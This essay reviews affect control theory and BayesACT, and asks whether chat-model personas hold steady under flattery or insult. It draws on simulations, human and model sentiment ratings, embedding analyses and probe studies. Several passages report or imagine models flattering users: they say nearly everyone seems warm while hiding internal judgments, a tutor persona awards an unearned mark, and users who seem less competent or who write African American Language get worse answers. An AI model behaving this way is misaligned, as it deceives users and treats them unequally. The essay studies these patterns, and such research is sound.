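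As an invented example, suppose that 90% of the samples describe a student, who should reply with an act whose evaluation is 1.0, and 10% describe a heckler, who should reply with one at −1.5. The user says "bah - give me something harder". In a survey that Hoey and colleagues ran for a tutoring program, people matched this remark to bragging, with an evaluation of −0.42. Using evaluation alone and the default amount of noise, the probability of a student falls from 90% to 85%. If the user instead says "You are not an effective teaching tool!", which people rated as criticism, with an evaluation of −2.65, the probability falls to 2%. If it had started at 99.9%, the same criticism would have lowered it to 71%.

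A belief can therefore flip in a single exchange, provided the alternative was already among the samples. If no sample is close to "heckler", further insults can't move the belief to that identity. Hoey and colleagues ran into this problem in their simulations, where the samples collapsed onto whichever early guess was closest to the truth. They solved it by adding a little random noise to any unknown identity.

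This makes late relabelling harder to use as a sign of deflection control. BayesACT can produce late relabelling when two distinct hypotheses compete, but it can also produce gradual change from the start when β is large. The timing of relabelling is therefore a weaker test of BayesACT than of the original theory.

### Simulated encounters

The University of Waterloo, where Hoey works, has published recordings of several simulated meetings. In one, an agent with a tutor's identity meets a student without knowing the student's identity, while Interact supplies the student's behaviour. The agent identifies the student after 2 exchanges, whereas an agent with a salesman's identity needs about 8 to identify a robber. The university attributes the difference to the tutor and student having fairly similar identities, while the salesman and robber have dissimilar ones that normally produce high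 deflection. It gives no settings for these two runs, so they illustrate the contrast but are weak evidence of how quickly agents identify others in general.

In a larger set of simulations, Hoey and colleagues ran 20 trials. For each trial, they drew two identities at random from the dictionary and ran ten interactions of 50 steps. Each agent knew its own identity and started with the dictionary's average identity as its guess about the other. The β for the other party was 0.001. About 50 samples were enough for the agents to identify each other, even with enough noise to make "apprehend" come across as "confide in", and the estimates usually settled within about 15 steps. At a much higher noise level, a tutor and a student failed to identify each other.

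Noise barely affected the deflection, because two agents that know each other's identities and expect each other to minimise deflection can predict each other's acts so well that they effectively ignore what they observe. So a smooth interaction in BayesACT doesn't show that either agent is responding to the other.

Another set of simulations tested whether an agent could follow a partner whose identity changed. When the partner moved through EPA space by 0.1 per step, with little noise, the squared error in the agent's estimate exceeded 1 in only 4 of 200 steps. In a harder example, the partner moved by 0.25 per step between a rather bad identity and a rather good one, and stayed at each for 40 steps. The agent's estimate lagged by about 30 steps, so for much of each stay the agent still treated its partner as having its previous identity.

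The simulation most relevant to personas involves an agent that starts with no clear identity of its own. Its initial variance was 2.0 for both its own identity and its partner's, where the default is 0.01. The partner knew its own identity but not the agent's. Affect control was strong (α = 0.1) and β was only 0.001. In some runs, the agent settled on an identity because of how its partner behaved towards it. Schröder and colleagues suggest that a child, or a new member of a group, may learn who they are in this way. Since the low β let the identity change little, the agent's initial uncertainty probably explains most of the change.

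### Several identities in one self

People also have more than one identity to maintain. *Bayesian Affect Control Theory of Self* (Hoey and Schröder, 2015) adds a second level to the model, based on earlier work by Neil MacKinnon and Heise. A person has a lasting sense of self and a more temporary one, which depends on the identities they have recently acted out. When the two don't match, the person feels inauthentic and looks for situations that will realign them.

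In the Bayesian version, each sense of self is a probability distribution. After every interaction, the temporary one changes like this:

s′ = ηs + (1 − η)a

Here s is the distribution for the recent self, a is the distribution for the identity just enacted, and η (eta), a number a little below 1, determines how slowly older experience fades. The formula mixes the two distributions without averaging the identities in them. Hoey and Schröder explain why with a fictional chief executive, Sara Sim, who acts as a powerful executive at work and in a less powerful female identity at home. The average of these two identities is closest to "businesswoman". They doubt that Sara would feel authentic as a businesswoman in both places, because she wants to enact each identity fully, the first at work and the second at dinner with her partner. They say only an experiment can settle whether people's identities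 mix or average.

Inauthenticity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much one differs from the other. Hoey and Schröder simulated a woman whose lasting self was half daughter and half employer, using 2,000 samples and an η of 0.95. Twenty steps with her mother strengthened the daughter identity, and twenty with an employee strengthened the employer identity. They then calculated how inauthentic she would feel after more time with each person.

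| After 20 steps with | More time with the employee | Time with a stranger | More time with the mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | 3.09 | 2.46 | 2.17 |
| A stranger | 2.37 | 2.96 | 2.27 |
| The mother | 2.18 | 2.38 | 2.80 |

Lower numbers are better, so she would go from the employee to her mother and back. This result follows fairly directly from the rule for choosing partners, so it is stronger evidence that the rule works as intended than evidence about people. It does extend the finding that students with low self-esteem sought out their critic, because here someone seeks whichever company restores the neglected part of the self. A chat model rarely chooses its users, so it would have to make any such repair within the conversation.

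### Comparisons with human behaviour

The most detailed comparison uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* placed 169 BayesACT agents in a network. Each game lasted 60 rounds, and in each round an agent made one choice that applied to all its neighbours. The paper ran 20 games for each combination of settings. Every agent's identity was a random mixture of "friend" and "scrooge", or came from a survey of people who had played the game. The sentiments for cooperating and defecting came from the same two sources. The paper checked the agents against five published findings about human players.

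| Finding about people | Result for BayesACT agents |
|---|---|
| The shape of the network makes little difference | No detectable difference in more than 90% of rounds |
| Cooperation falls from 55–70% to below 20–40% in about 20 rounds, then levels off | Usually changed by less than 5% |
| Cooperating earns less than defecting | True for all settings |
| People cooperate more if they cooperated last time | True for all settings with the default ratings, and 4% with the players' ratings |
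| They also cooperate more if most neighbours did | True for 22% of settings with the default ratings, and 44% with the players' ratings |
| Most players mix their choices, and very few always make the same one | True for one version with the default ratings, and never with the players' ratings |

The fourth and fifth rows are two halves of one finding. The paper counts four matches out of five, which seems generous. With ratings from real players, which ought to make the agents more realistic, the agents almost never showed the first half of that finding and never divided into the human types of player. The paper attributes this to real players seeing less emotional difference between cooperating and defecting, which produces less deflection in the agents and so weaker reactions. Still, BayesACT did better than agents that copied their neighbours. Those agents reproduced only the pattern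 their designers had built in.

The most interesting failure is that the agents' cooperation did not decline as people's does. People who meet defectors presumably stop seeing them as friends, and soon stop cooperating. BayesACT agents also come to see a defector more negatively, but slowly, because β was set to its low default. The paper suggests that a higher β would bring earlier retaliation and perhaps the human decline, but it did not test this. Each agent also treated all its neighbours as a single averaged opponent, which must have made its view of any one defector less distinct.

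In a small pilot with human users, Hoey and colleagues built a tutor that set practice questions for a graduate entrance exam and chose its emotional tone with BayesACT. Ten people used it for about 20 minutes, and ten others used a version that chose its tone at random. Users of the BayesACT tutor found the dialogue simpler and more natural and the responses less awkward, but they didn't find the tutor significantly more enjoyable or human. Mean deflection was 2.9, against 4.5 for the random tutor. The random tutor was a weak comparison, since it could respond to a wrong answer by wondering whether the student was "just too stupid for this".

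*Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (Hoey and MacKinnon, 2019) applies a revised BayesACT to experiments on fairness, dissonance and conformity. In this version, the harder the facts are to predict, the more people rely on shared feelings rather than deliberate calculation. This agrees with experiments in which people cooperated more when risks were hard to judge. Surprise can also lead to relabelling. When a good person does something bad, beliefs about how everyone feels become less certain, and people start to reason about whether the person was really good or the act really bad. However, Hoey and MacKinnon were explaining results that other researchers had already found, which is easier than predicting new ones. None of these comparisons measures how quickly people revise an identity, so the human value of β remains unknown.

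### What this would mean for a persona

BayesACT suggests how a chat model might keep or lose a persona. A model that keeps its persona would have a low β for its own identity and a confident prior, meaning a narrow initial belief about who it is. In a model that abandons its persona, the posterior (its belief after the conversation so far) would have moved to another identity. This mapping is a hypothesis. Programmers gave the simulated agents a β and a prior, but a language model may contain nothing that corresponds to either.

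If the hypothesis is right, models could lose a persona in more than one way. After the strict Latin tutor gives an unearned mark, a low β would keep the tutor's identity in place and leave a deflection to correct. With a high β, the identity would move towards the lenient impression, and the next reply should be lenient too. With a vague prior, the model might quickly adopt the identity of the old school friend the user describes, then maintain it as firmly as another model maintains the tutor's.

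The tutor persona also exists alongside the Assistant persona, which resembles Sara Sim's situation more than a single identity that softens. A flattered model might shift probability from the tutor to the Assistant without becoming a lenient tutor. Its identity might also not change at all, because a BayesACT agent can act against its identity when a practical goal is worth the deflection. A model that strongly favours pleasing the user could therefore award full marks while still estimating itself to be a strict tutor. That one reply would look the same in each case.

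This flexibility is also a weakness, because with a suitable β BayesACT can fit either a persona that recovers from a disturbance or one that follows the conversation. Its predictions can be proved wrong only if researchers estimate the parameters from some conversations and test them on others. Hoey and colleagues also warn that the affect control principle loses its predictive power when one party is trying to manipulate the other, and both then need to plan further ahead. Many jailbreaks are manipulation of this kind, so BayesACT's simple predictions may be least reliable for jailbreaks, even though developers would especially like to predict them.

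## Whether models share human sentiments about identities and behaviours

Both the original theory and BayesACT start from stored sentiments, so it matters how close a model's sentiments are to people's. If a model had learned that tutors are timid, it could give the Latin student full marks and still maintain the tutor's identity, because the identity it was restoring would be a timid one. A researcher who calculated deflection from human ratings would conclude that the persona had failed to maintain its identity, even though the control loop had worked.

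Researchers can prompt a model to rate words, as sociologists ask people to do, or calculate ratings from the numbers that represent those words inside the network. The two methods may give different ratings. *Artificial Impressions* (2025), a paper on the impressions models form of their users, infers these impressions from internal activity because prompting for them gives inconsistent answers.

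### Asking models for ratings

The most direct evidence comes from *Affective connotations according to LLMs* (2025), by Combs, Dametto and colleagues including Smith-Lovin, Schröder and Hoey. In it, three models rated words for identities, behaviours, modifiers and settings in American English, French and German. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, and Meta's Llama 3.1. The models' ratings correlated strongly with human ones but tended to be too extreme, and the relations between evaluation, potency and activity only loosely matched those in human ratings.

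A model's ratings can correlate strongly with human ratings and still contain quite large errors. Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so a model that doubled every human rating would correlate perfectly with people. Such errors matter more for deflection, which is calculated by squaring differences between ratings.

This example illustrates the effect by using Heise's simplified equation to predict how good a tutor will seem after helping or disappointing a student. *Generating Emotionally Aligned Responses in Dialogues using Affect Control Theory* (2020) gives the tutor a profile of 1.5, 1.4 and −0.2, and the student 1.5, 0.3 and 0.7. *Predicting Affective Impressions in Human-Computer Interaction* (Shank, Hammond and Sajjad, 2025) quotes American ratings for helping someone (3.43, 2.56, 1.62) and disappointing someone (−2.42, −0.30, −0.33). In the last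 column, every rating is 25% further from zero, a figure chosen only for the example.

| | Human ratings | Stretched ratings |
|---|---|---|
| How good a tutor normally seems | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| After helping a student | 2.32 | 3.18 |
| Squared gap | 0.68 | 1.69 |
| After disappointing a student | −1.02 | −1.36 |
| Squared gap | 6.36 | 10.47 |

If stretching the ratings only changed their units, both squared gaps would grow by 56%. Instead, the gap for disappointing grows by 65% and the gap for helping by 150%, because the equation multiplies some ratings together and includes a constant that stays the same. With the stretched ratings, even a helpful tutor seems noticeably out of character.

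The effect is larger in BayesACT because probability falls exponentially as deflection rises. At the default setting, and counting only this one gap, helping is about 290 times as probable as disappointing with the human ratings and about 6,500 times as probable with the stretched ratings. A model with the stretched sentiments would seem far more rigid in its roles than a person, even if its control loop were otherwise identical.

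A researcher could correct a model's uniformly exaggerated ratings by shrinking them before use. This would not fix the other fault that Combs and colleagues found, because shrinking each scale separately leaves the correlations between scales unchanged. A model that linked goodness and power too closely would still do so.

### How the question changes the rating

Some of the extremity in models' ratings may come from how researchers ask for them. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate from −50 to 50 how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. When each sum came in a separate prompt, the models hardly distinguished small sums from large ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated wins of £2 or less at about three quarters of the maximum.

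Two of the models also rated all the sums together in one prompt, and their ratings became almost proportional to the money. A tenfold larger win or loss made the rating between seven and ten times as strong, compared with only about one and a half times when they rated each sum separately. When the models could see only their earlier ratings, the increase was somewhere in between.

If words behave like sums of money, a model will rate "thief" near the bad end of the scale when it appears alone, and more moderately in a list that also contains "murderer". This is an extrapolation, since the experiment did not include identities. Models could still have stable sentiments, because people's ratings change in a similar way when they can compare items. But a researcher who measured a model's fundamental sentiments one word at a time and its later impressions in a long conversation might mistake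 the effect of context for deflection.

Models' ratings of an item also vary less from run to run than human ratings vary from person to person. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, ran each of five models twenty times on words and images that people had already rated. They found this smaller variation in every set, although the prompt told the models to use the whole scale. On one standard set of words, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.90 for pleasantness and 0.79 for arousal, which roughly correspond to evaluation and activity.

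Twenty runs of a model are therefore more like one person answering twenty times than like twenty people. This matters little for Heise's original equations, which use only averages. BayesACT also requires the uncertainty of each sentiment, and an estimate from repeated runs would probably be too small. The study did not measure potency.

### Which culture's sentiments

A high correlation with American ratings doesn't show that a model has specifically American sentiments. *Cultural variations in sentiments* (Heise, 2014) reanalysed data from 17 cultures and found that most concepts get very similar ratings in all of them. If American and German ratings correlated at 0.9, for example, a model that gave German words their American ratings would also correlate at 0.9 with German ratings, without having learned anything about how Germans feel.

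A better test would use the minority of concepts on which cultures disagree. Combs and colleagues took a step in that direction by comparing languages. Models tended to do better on English words than on French or German ones, although the advantage depended on the scale and the kind of word. This fits earlier findings that language models are biased towards English and towards American views. *Emotional Lexicons*, by Iaroshenko and Loukachevitch, found that models adapted to Russian agreed better with ratings of Russian words than international models such as Llama 3 did. Further training on a language apparently helps, though that result concerns emotional associations, not EPA profiles.

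The errors are likely to matter most for contested identities. A model may do well on "nurse", which people in most places see as good, and badly on the identities that divided the gay and Unitarian congregations. A deflection calculated from one group's dictionary could then make a persona look unstable when the model is maintaining another group's version of it.

### Reading sentiments from embeddings

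A language model first looks up each word or part of a word in a table that assigns it a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The table stays the same in every conversation, while the activity in later layers changes with the text. The table is therefore a natural place to look for something like fundamental sentiments, which events should change little according to affect control theory.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared these tables with a survey of 1,750 Americans. For each of 28 scales, they took ten pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", and averaged the differences between the paired embeddings to get a direction. They measured how closely each of 301 words pointed in that direction. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the results correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. These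 correlations are lower than those for GPT-4o's answers, but the table contains only what the network stores about a word before processing any context.

The scales also correlated with each other in much the same way as in people. For example, words that scored as kind tended to score as soft. Kozlowski and colleagues used principal components analysis to find the axes that captured most of the variation. The first three captured 40 to 55% of it, compared with the roughly 11% expected if the 28 scales had been unrelated. Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

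Evaluation was the clearest axis, and the bad–good scale contributed most to it in all three Gemma models. The second axis ran from "plain" and "base" to "spicy", "fiery" and "charming", instead of measuring potency as expected. The scales that contributed most to it were blank–colourful and bland–savoury, and Kozlowski and colleagues call it "vibrancy". The third axis was approximately activity, with "rapid" and "danger" at one end and "calm" and "slow" at the other.

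The choice of words and scales can't explain the difference, because the survey used the same ones and produced an axis of power, with "lazy" and "soft" at one end and "sword" and "army" at the other. But the scales that contributed most to that axis were passive–active and slow–fast, so power was hard to separate from activity in the human data too. The difference may arise because a network learns a word's embedding largely from the words that occur near it. "Spicy" and "fiery" occur near similar words, whereas power depends more on who does what to whom, which a table of single words captures poorly. Later layers, which combine words into events, may represent power better.

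The method could also miss potency that is present. Principal components are the directions in which ratings vary most, so a network might encode potency accurately but too weakly for it to form one of the first three. In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) looked for power directly. He fitted directions in GloVe, an older set of word embeddings, to human ratings of nearly 14,000 English words for valence, arousal and dominance, which are close relatives of evaluation, activity and potency. The directions correlated with the ratings at 0.73 for valence, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal, so even a simple embedding contains a good deal of information about power.

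However, that information overlapped heavily with goodness. When Plisiecki placed 27 emotions from Reddit comments along the same directions, their dominance and valence correlated at 0.96. Anger and disgust came out as more dominant than fear and nervousness, as one would expect, only after he removed the effect of valence.

Affect control theory requires separate scales for goodness and power (potency). People in Shank, Hammond and Sajjad's survey rated a computer virus as extremely bad (−3.20) but quite powerful (1.88), and its closest match among human identities was "murderess". A model that treated power as a kind of goodness would rate a virus or a villain as weak. It would also tend to rate the Latin tutor as less nice after giving in to flattery, even if the tutor had only become less powerful. The GloVe result is a reason to measure potency carefully in chat models, but GloVe is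 not a chat model, so the result isn't evidence that chat models confuse potency with goodness.

### How people rate artificial identities

The Assistant persona has no agreed profile in the theory's dictionaries, but Daniel Shank, a psychologist who studies how people perceive AI, has collected ratings for several labels that might fit it. In *Software Program, Bot, or Artificial Intelligence?* (Shank, Burns and colleagues, 2020), 59 Americans rated 25 general terms for technology. For the 2025 study, 151 Americans each rated 50 technologies drawn at random from a list of 128, and the researchers kept the 69 best known. The last column of the table gives the human identity with the most similar profile.

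| Label | Evaluation | Potency | Activity | Closest human identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | 1.87 | 1.71 | 1.30 | Deputy |
| Virtual assistant | 1.80 | 1.60 | 0.99 | Education administrator |
| Artificial intelligence | 1.13 | 1.41 | 0.48 | White-collar worker |
| Intelligent agent | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.49 | Person |
| Chatbot | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.74 | Unwed parent |
| Customer service bot | 0.03 | −0.26 | −0.11 | Pagan |
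| Bot | −0.38 | 1.10 | 0.08 | Bureaucrat |

A developer might reasonably call the same product a virtual assistant or a chatbot, but people feel very differently about these terms. The squared differences between the two labels' profiles add up to 5.8, slightly more than the 5.29 by which shouting at a patient moves a nurse's evaluation. So a researcher's choice of label for the Assistant could affect the calculated deflection as much as a serious breach of role does.

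The ratings also complicate the idea that the Assistant is nice but not very powerful. "Virtual assistant" has a potency of 1.60, slightly above the tutor's 1.4. The two labels differ by only 0.3 in evaluation, and the largest difference is in activity, where the assistant rates higher. If this profile fits the Assistant, a model that switched from tutor back to the Assistant would hardly move in EPA space, except in activity, and a researcher who tracked only these three numbers could easily miss the change of persona. If the chatbot's profile fits instead, the same change would be large.

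People did not agree closely on these ratings. The potency ratings for "artificial intelligence" had a standard deviation of 2.05 on a scale from −4 to 4, so many individuals must have seen it as much weaker or stronger than the average. The evaluation rating for "robot" was 1.27 in the first survey and 0.69 in the second. Opinion may have changed, but the samples also differed, and the raters in the second were mostly young women. More than a quarter of those who saw "chatbot" skipped it as unfamiliar. Shank and colleagues left ChatGPT out of the 2025 study, so the ratings may not accurately reflect how people feel about current chat models.

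Their other results suggest that people see AI differently from other computers. In the 2020 survey, people rated a technology as less good the more it seemed to act on its own. In *Humans Are Perceived as Better, But Weaker, Than Artificial Intelligence*, Shank, Bowen and colleagues (2021) found that 549 participants rated both humans and ordinary computer systems as better than AIs, and humans as weaker and less active than either. Heise's equations, which researchers estimated from events between people, also work slightly less well for technologies. They predicted how good a technology would seem after an event to within one point in 66% of cases, compared with 86% for people with similar profiles.

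All of these ratings come from humans. A model might rate "chatbot" or "virtual assistant" quite differently, particularly if its developer has trained it on a flattering description of an assistant. In an experiment on the Assistant persona, the model's ratings would matter at least as much as the public's.

### Knowing a sentiment and acting on it

A model can reproduce a culture's sentiments without its behaviour depending on them. Similarly, one of the Unitarians could have memorised the gay congregation's ratings and still acted on their own sentiments. Affect control theory requires more than knowledge of the sentiments, because it holds that people act to bring events back into line with them.

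The embeddings offer some evidence that stored sentiments at least affect what a model says. Kozlowski and colleagues changed a word's embedding and then asked the model which of two opposites it associated with the word. When they moved "winter" towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to associate it with "kind". This side effect was larger when the two scales were more closely aligned in the embeddings. In the smallest model, it averaged about ten percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the embeddings themselves. But it only concerns how the model describes winter, and a model could use the same information to describe a tutor without using it when acting as one.

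Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate how wins and losses would feel and to choose between a gamble and a certain sum, to test whether the ratings were linked to the choices. Most models rated wins as more intense than equal losses, but this difference largely disappeared in their choices. The ratings did not reliably predict the choices better than the amounts of money did.

These results show a clear gap between the ratings models gave to single outcomes and the choices they made, but they are weaker evidence that the ratings have no influence at all. Every choice involves comparing two options, and when models rated outcomes side by side, their ratings were nearly proportional to money. The ratings and the amounts of money therefore predict almost the same choices, so the experiment could hardly have separated their effects. Gambles are also very different from identities, and a model's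 sentiments about tutors might influence its behaviour even if its ratings of money do not.

A closer test for identities would give one model different labels and compare its behaviour. "Virtual assistant" and "chatbot" are suitable because they describe similar jobs but differ by 1.67 in potency. If sentiments influence behaviour, the model should be more assertive as a "virtual assistant", for instance by contradicting a mistaken user more firmly. If the model can only reproduce the ratings, it should behave the same under both labels, even though it rates them differently when asked.

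## Whether models revise impressions when someone acts out of character

Hoey and colleagues define affect control in terms of the impressions that actors themselves experience, so stored sentiments alone are not enough for it. If a model's impressions barely change in response to events, a researcher could use human ratings to calculate a large deflection even though the model itself had nothing to correct.

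### Why an unmoved impression leaves nothing to correct

When a nurse shouts at a patient, the standard equations lower the nurse's evaluation by 2.30 points. The table shows what happens if an observer's impression of the nurse changes by less than that. It counts only this gap in evaluation. The last column uses BayesACT's default settings.

| How far the impression moves, compared with the prediction | Gap | Squared gap | A perfectly nurse-like act is more probable by a factor of |
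|---|---|---|---|
| All the way | 2.30 | 5.29 | 198 |
| Half as far | 1.15 | 1.32 | 3.8 |
| A fifth as far | 0.46 | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| Not at all | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If an observer's impression moves only a fifth as far, the deflection is only 4% as large, because deflection is calculated from squared differences. That observer would consider a nurse almost as likely to shout as to behave ideally.

Such an observer would also have trouble choosing a repair. If acts hardly change the impression of the nurse, soothing the patient would improve that impression little more than shouting again. The observer would also be unlikely to relabel the nurse, because every identity would fit the acts about equally well. Impressions of the patient and of the act could still produce some deflection, so this argument applies fully only to a model whose impressions of the nurse, the patient and the act all hardly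 change.

### An experiment with 26,000 events

The most direct test is *Impact of LLM Alignment on Impression Formation in Social Interactions* (2025), by Ala Tak, Anahita Bolourani, Daniel Shank and Jonathan Gratch. They wrote nearly 26,000 synthetic events, each with an actor, a behaviour and a recipient, and varied them systematically in valence, arousal and dominance. They then compared the models' impressions, which were about gender, with the theory's predictions.

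Most of the models came from Meta's Llama 3 family. Llama-Instruct is Meta's chat version, Tulu-3 is a version post-trained by the Allen Institute for AI, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill was trained on the written reasoning of a larger DeepSeek model. Since these models have closely related pretraining, differences between them should mostly reflect what developers did afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4 served as a baseline.

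The actor's identity overwhelmingly determined the models' impressions, whatever the actor did and to whom. Tak (2025), in *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)*, calls this a kind of rigidity, in which certain actors get a default social meaning. In affect control theory, by contrast, impressions also depend considerably on the behaviour and on both people's roles.

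Post-training, which gives a chat model its persona, did not reliably help models notice when someone breaks a role. Some models became more extreme in their preferences, and others moved further from the theory's predictions. Tak reports that the shifts were hard to predict in nearly every case and rarely reflected the context of the event.

If models judge their own personas in this way, the strict Latin tutor would still count as a strict tutor after conceding an unearned mark, and its next reply would be about as strict as usual. Deflection control predicts a sterner reply, and continuation predicts a softer one. Flattery and insults would not shift the tutor much either, because they are only events. Telling it that it is really an old school friend would shift it easily, because that changes its label, which alone determines the impression. This is an inference from how the models judged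 other people, and the experiment did not test it.

### How far the result can be trusted

The experiment compared the models with the theory's predictions, not with new human ratings of the same events, so the models could have disagreed with the theory because the theory was wrong about people. Shank and colleagues provide a check on this. They asked 405 Americans to rate actors who had just helped, pleased, failed or disappointed someone. For human actors, the theory's predictions were within one point of the ratings 86% of the time for evaluation, 87% for activity and 61% for potency.

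These figures rule out the idea that people ignore acts too. Heise's simplified equation predicts that any given actor will seem at least 2.4 points better after helping or pleasing a person than after failing or disappointing one. If someone's impression of the actor never changed, it could be within a point of the prediction for at most two of the four acts, or 50% of the time. People did far better than that on evaluation, so their impressions must respond strongly to what the actor does.

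The theory is a less certain benchmark for a model's own persona. When the actor was a conversational technology such as Siri or a chatbot, the theory's predictions were within a point of people's ratings only about two thirds of the time on each scale. Shank and colleagues also cite earlier findings that a computer usually makes a less extreme impression than a human who does the same thing, often because people see it as having less agency. If the Assistant counts as a computer, a model whose impression of it changes less than the equations predict may be responding as people would.

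Using gender as the measure is a bigger problem. Many occupations have strong gender associations, and shouting doesn't change a nurse's occupation. A model could become much less sure that the nurse is kind without changing its estimate of whether the nurse is a woman. The theory's predictions for the same events did depend on the act, so the disagreement with the theory is real. But the models' impressions of goodness and power, which are the ones used in the deflection formula, may not be as rigid.

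The models are also old. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the others from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the chat models of 2026. Work on related judgements gives little basis for predicting how those newer models would respond. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction* (2026), which compares several models' ratings of described people with human ratings, notes that earlier studies found models both overstating and understating effects, depending on the task.

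A replication would need to ask for impressions in different ways, because models may distinguish kind from unkind nurses better when rating them side by side, as they did with sums of money. However, Marks and Vollberg warn that asking for a terse numbered list may itself encourage a model to spread its ratings across the scale. A model that rated a nurse before and after the shouting in one list might therefore give different ratings because of the format rather than the shouting.

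### Impressions that models hold but do not report

*Artificial Impressions*, by Nicholas Deas and Kathleen McKeown, measures the impressions models form of their users in terms of warmth (whether someone seems to mean well) and competence (whether they seem able to act on it). Warmth is close to evaluation, and competence partly overlaps with potency, though someone can be powerful without being competent.

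Deas and McKeown had three small models write messages from users with given traits. For a caring but unintelligent user, one model wrote a friendly, badly misspelt request for help with a new laptop. They then showed each model its own messages and asked whether the writer was warm or cold, and competent or incompetent. In one version the user asked what the model thought of them, while in the other the question was about the author of a text. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the original traits, where guessing would score about 50%.

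| Model | Warmth, user asks | Warmth, about an author | Competence, user asks | Competence, about an author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 48 | 62 | 52 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 52 | 81 | 52 | 65 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 48 | 74 | 57 | 61 |

When the user asked, the models did little better than chance because they nearly always answered positively. Versions without instruction tuning were also inconsistent but did not necessarily lean towards praise, so Deas and McKeown suggest that post-training may bring out the flattery. The 8B Llama model could evidently distinguish warm messages from cold ones, since it did so four times out of five when the writer was a third party.

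The researchers then looked for these impressions inside the networks using linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. To train and test the probes, each model wrote about 275,000 messages based on 131 warmth traits and 104 competence traits. The best probes identified warmth with 80–90% accuracy and competence with 75–85%, and usually worked best around the middle layers. They also outperformed classifiers that only counted words, so the networks represented more than rude or polite vocabulary.

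Comparing the probes with the models' answers is a little unfair, because the probes were trained on many labelled examples and the models answered without any. But the gap is too large and too one-sided for the probes' training to explain entirely. A model that tells almost every user they seem warm, but can separate warm from cold writers when they are not in the conversation, has information that it leaves out of its answers to the user.

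These internal impressions also predicted how the models replied to real people. Deas and McKeown applied the probes to the first messages of 2,000 real conversations and examined the models' responses. Users who seemed warmer or more competent got better answers, as judged by a much larger Llama model. Users who seemed less competent got more hedging. With length and warmth held constant, the fitted equations imply that a user the probes scored as certainly competent would get between a third and a half as many hedging terms as one scored as certainly incompetent.

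This is a correlation, and a clear, well-written question is easier to answer well whatever impression the model forms of the writer. Texts in African American Language also scored lower on the probes for competence, and slightly lower for warmth, than their counterparts in the English of white Americans. The paired texts were meant to have the same content, so part of the impression depended on who the writer seemed to be. This is broadly in line with the weight Tak and colleagues found that models give to identity, and it is also a serious bias.

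### How a comparison could be invisible

Suppose the Latin student has been polite for ten messages and then calls the tutor a fraud. If an experimenter asks for the model's impression of the student before and after the insult, the model might answer both times that the student is warm and competent. The deflection calculated from these answers would be zero. But the model's internal estimate of the student's warmth might have fallen sharply, and that change could lead it to give a cooler reply. The transcript would then show a correction without showing the error that prompted it.

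*Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a later paper that Tak worked on, compared two ways of giving models an emotion before they chose whether to gamble. Models given mild fear through the prompt never gambled. When the experimenters instead induced fear by altering the models' internal activity, the models became more cautious but still responded to the size of the payoff, as people do, although the effects were smaller and less reliable. The rigidity in Tak's earlier experiment might likewise be partly a feature of the models' outputs. That experiment must have taken at least GPT-4's impressions from what it wrote, because OpenAI does not publish the model's internal activity.

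None of this is evidence that the model compares a user's behavior with what it expects of that user. The link between competence and hedging could arise if the model only registers how competent the user seems. One test would be to have a user write the same clumsy message as a child and as a professor. Clumsiness is out of character only for the professor, so a model that makes the comparison should react more strongly to the professor, even when the probes rate both writers as equally competent.

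Deas and McKeown measured only the first message of each conversation, so they could not observe an impression changing. A follow-up study could apply the probes after every message. If the tutor's internal impression of the student did not change after the insult, that would be much better evidence of insensitivity than an unchanged answer to a question.

### Judging one's own acts

Affect control theory also requires an agent to revise its impression of itself, and neither experiment measured that. Models may judge themselves less accurately than they judge others. If they flatter users who ask for an opinion, they may also describe their own conduct too favorably, which would hide the lapses that should produce deflection. But a model can also read its own replies, which are often much longer than the user's messages, so it may have more evidence about itself than about the user.

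The little evidence on how models respond to their own acts is mixed. GPT-4o changed its evaluation of Putin after writing an essay about him, and changed it more when it had apparently chosen which side to take. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) reports a weaker tendency in agents that simulate people. In one experiment, these agents chose between items and then rated them again. People tend to like the chosen item more after a hard choice. The designers gave some agents a decision procedure based on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, and these agents raised their rating of the chosen item by 1.18 on average after a hard choice. Agents with only a minimal procedure raised it by 0.20.

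The minimal agents are the closer comparison for an ordinary chat model, because nobody had told them to make their attitudes match their choices. However, one study measured opinions of a politician and the other measured opinions of an item, and neither measured the models' views of themselves. A tutor that gives a translation a mark it hasn't earned might justify the mark by coming to think better of the translation, and still see itself as strict.

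## Whether a model has an internal reference point for its persona

Even a model that detected its own lapses would need something to compare them with. In a control system, this is the set point, the value the system works to restore. The system also needs to measure its distance from the set point and make a correction that grows with that distance. In cruise control, the driver sets a speed, and the system measures how far the car falls below it on a hill and opens the throttle further the more speed the car has lost.

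Recovery after a push is weak evidence that a model has a set point, because a strong habit could produce the same recovery. A car with its throttle jammed in one position holds a steady speed on a level road, slows down on a hill, and regains its old speed on the flat, although nothing in the car has measured the speed. Similarly, a chat model with a strong habit would reply normally to normal messages and strangely to strange ones, and it would recover as soon as the strange messages stopped. Extra effort against the push is much better evidence of a set point.

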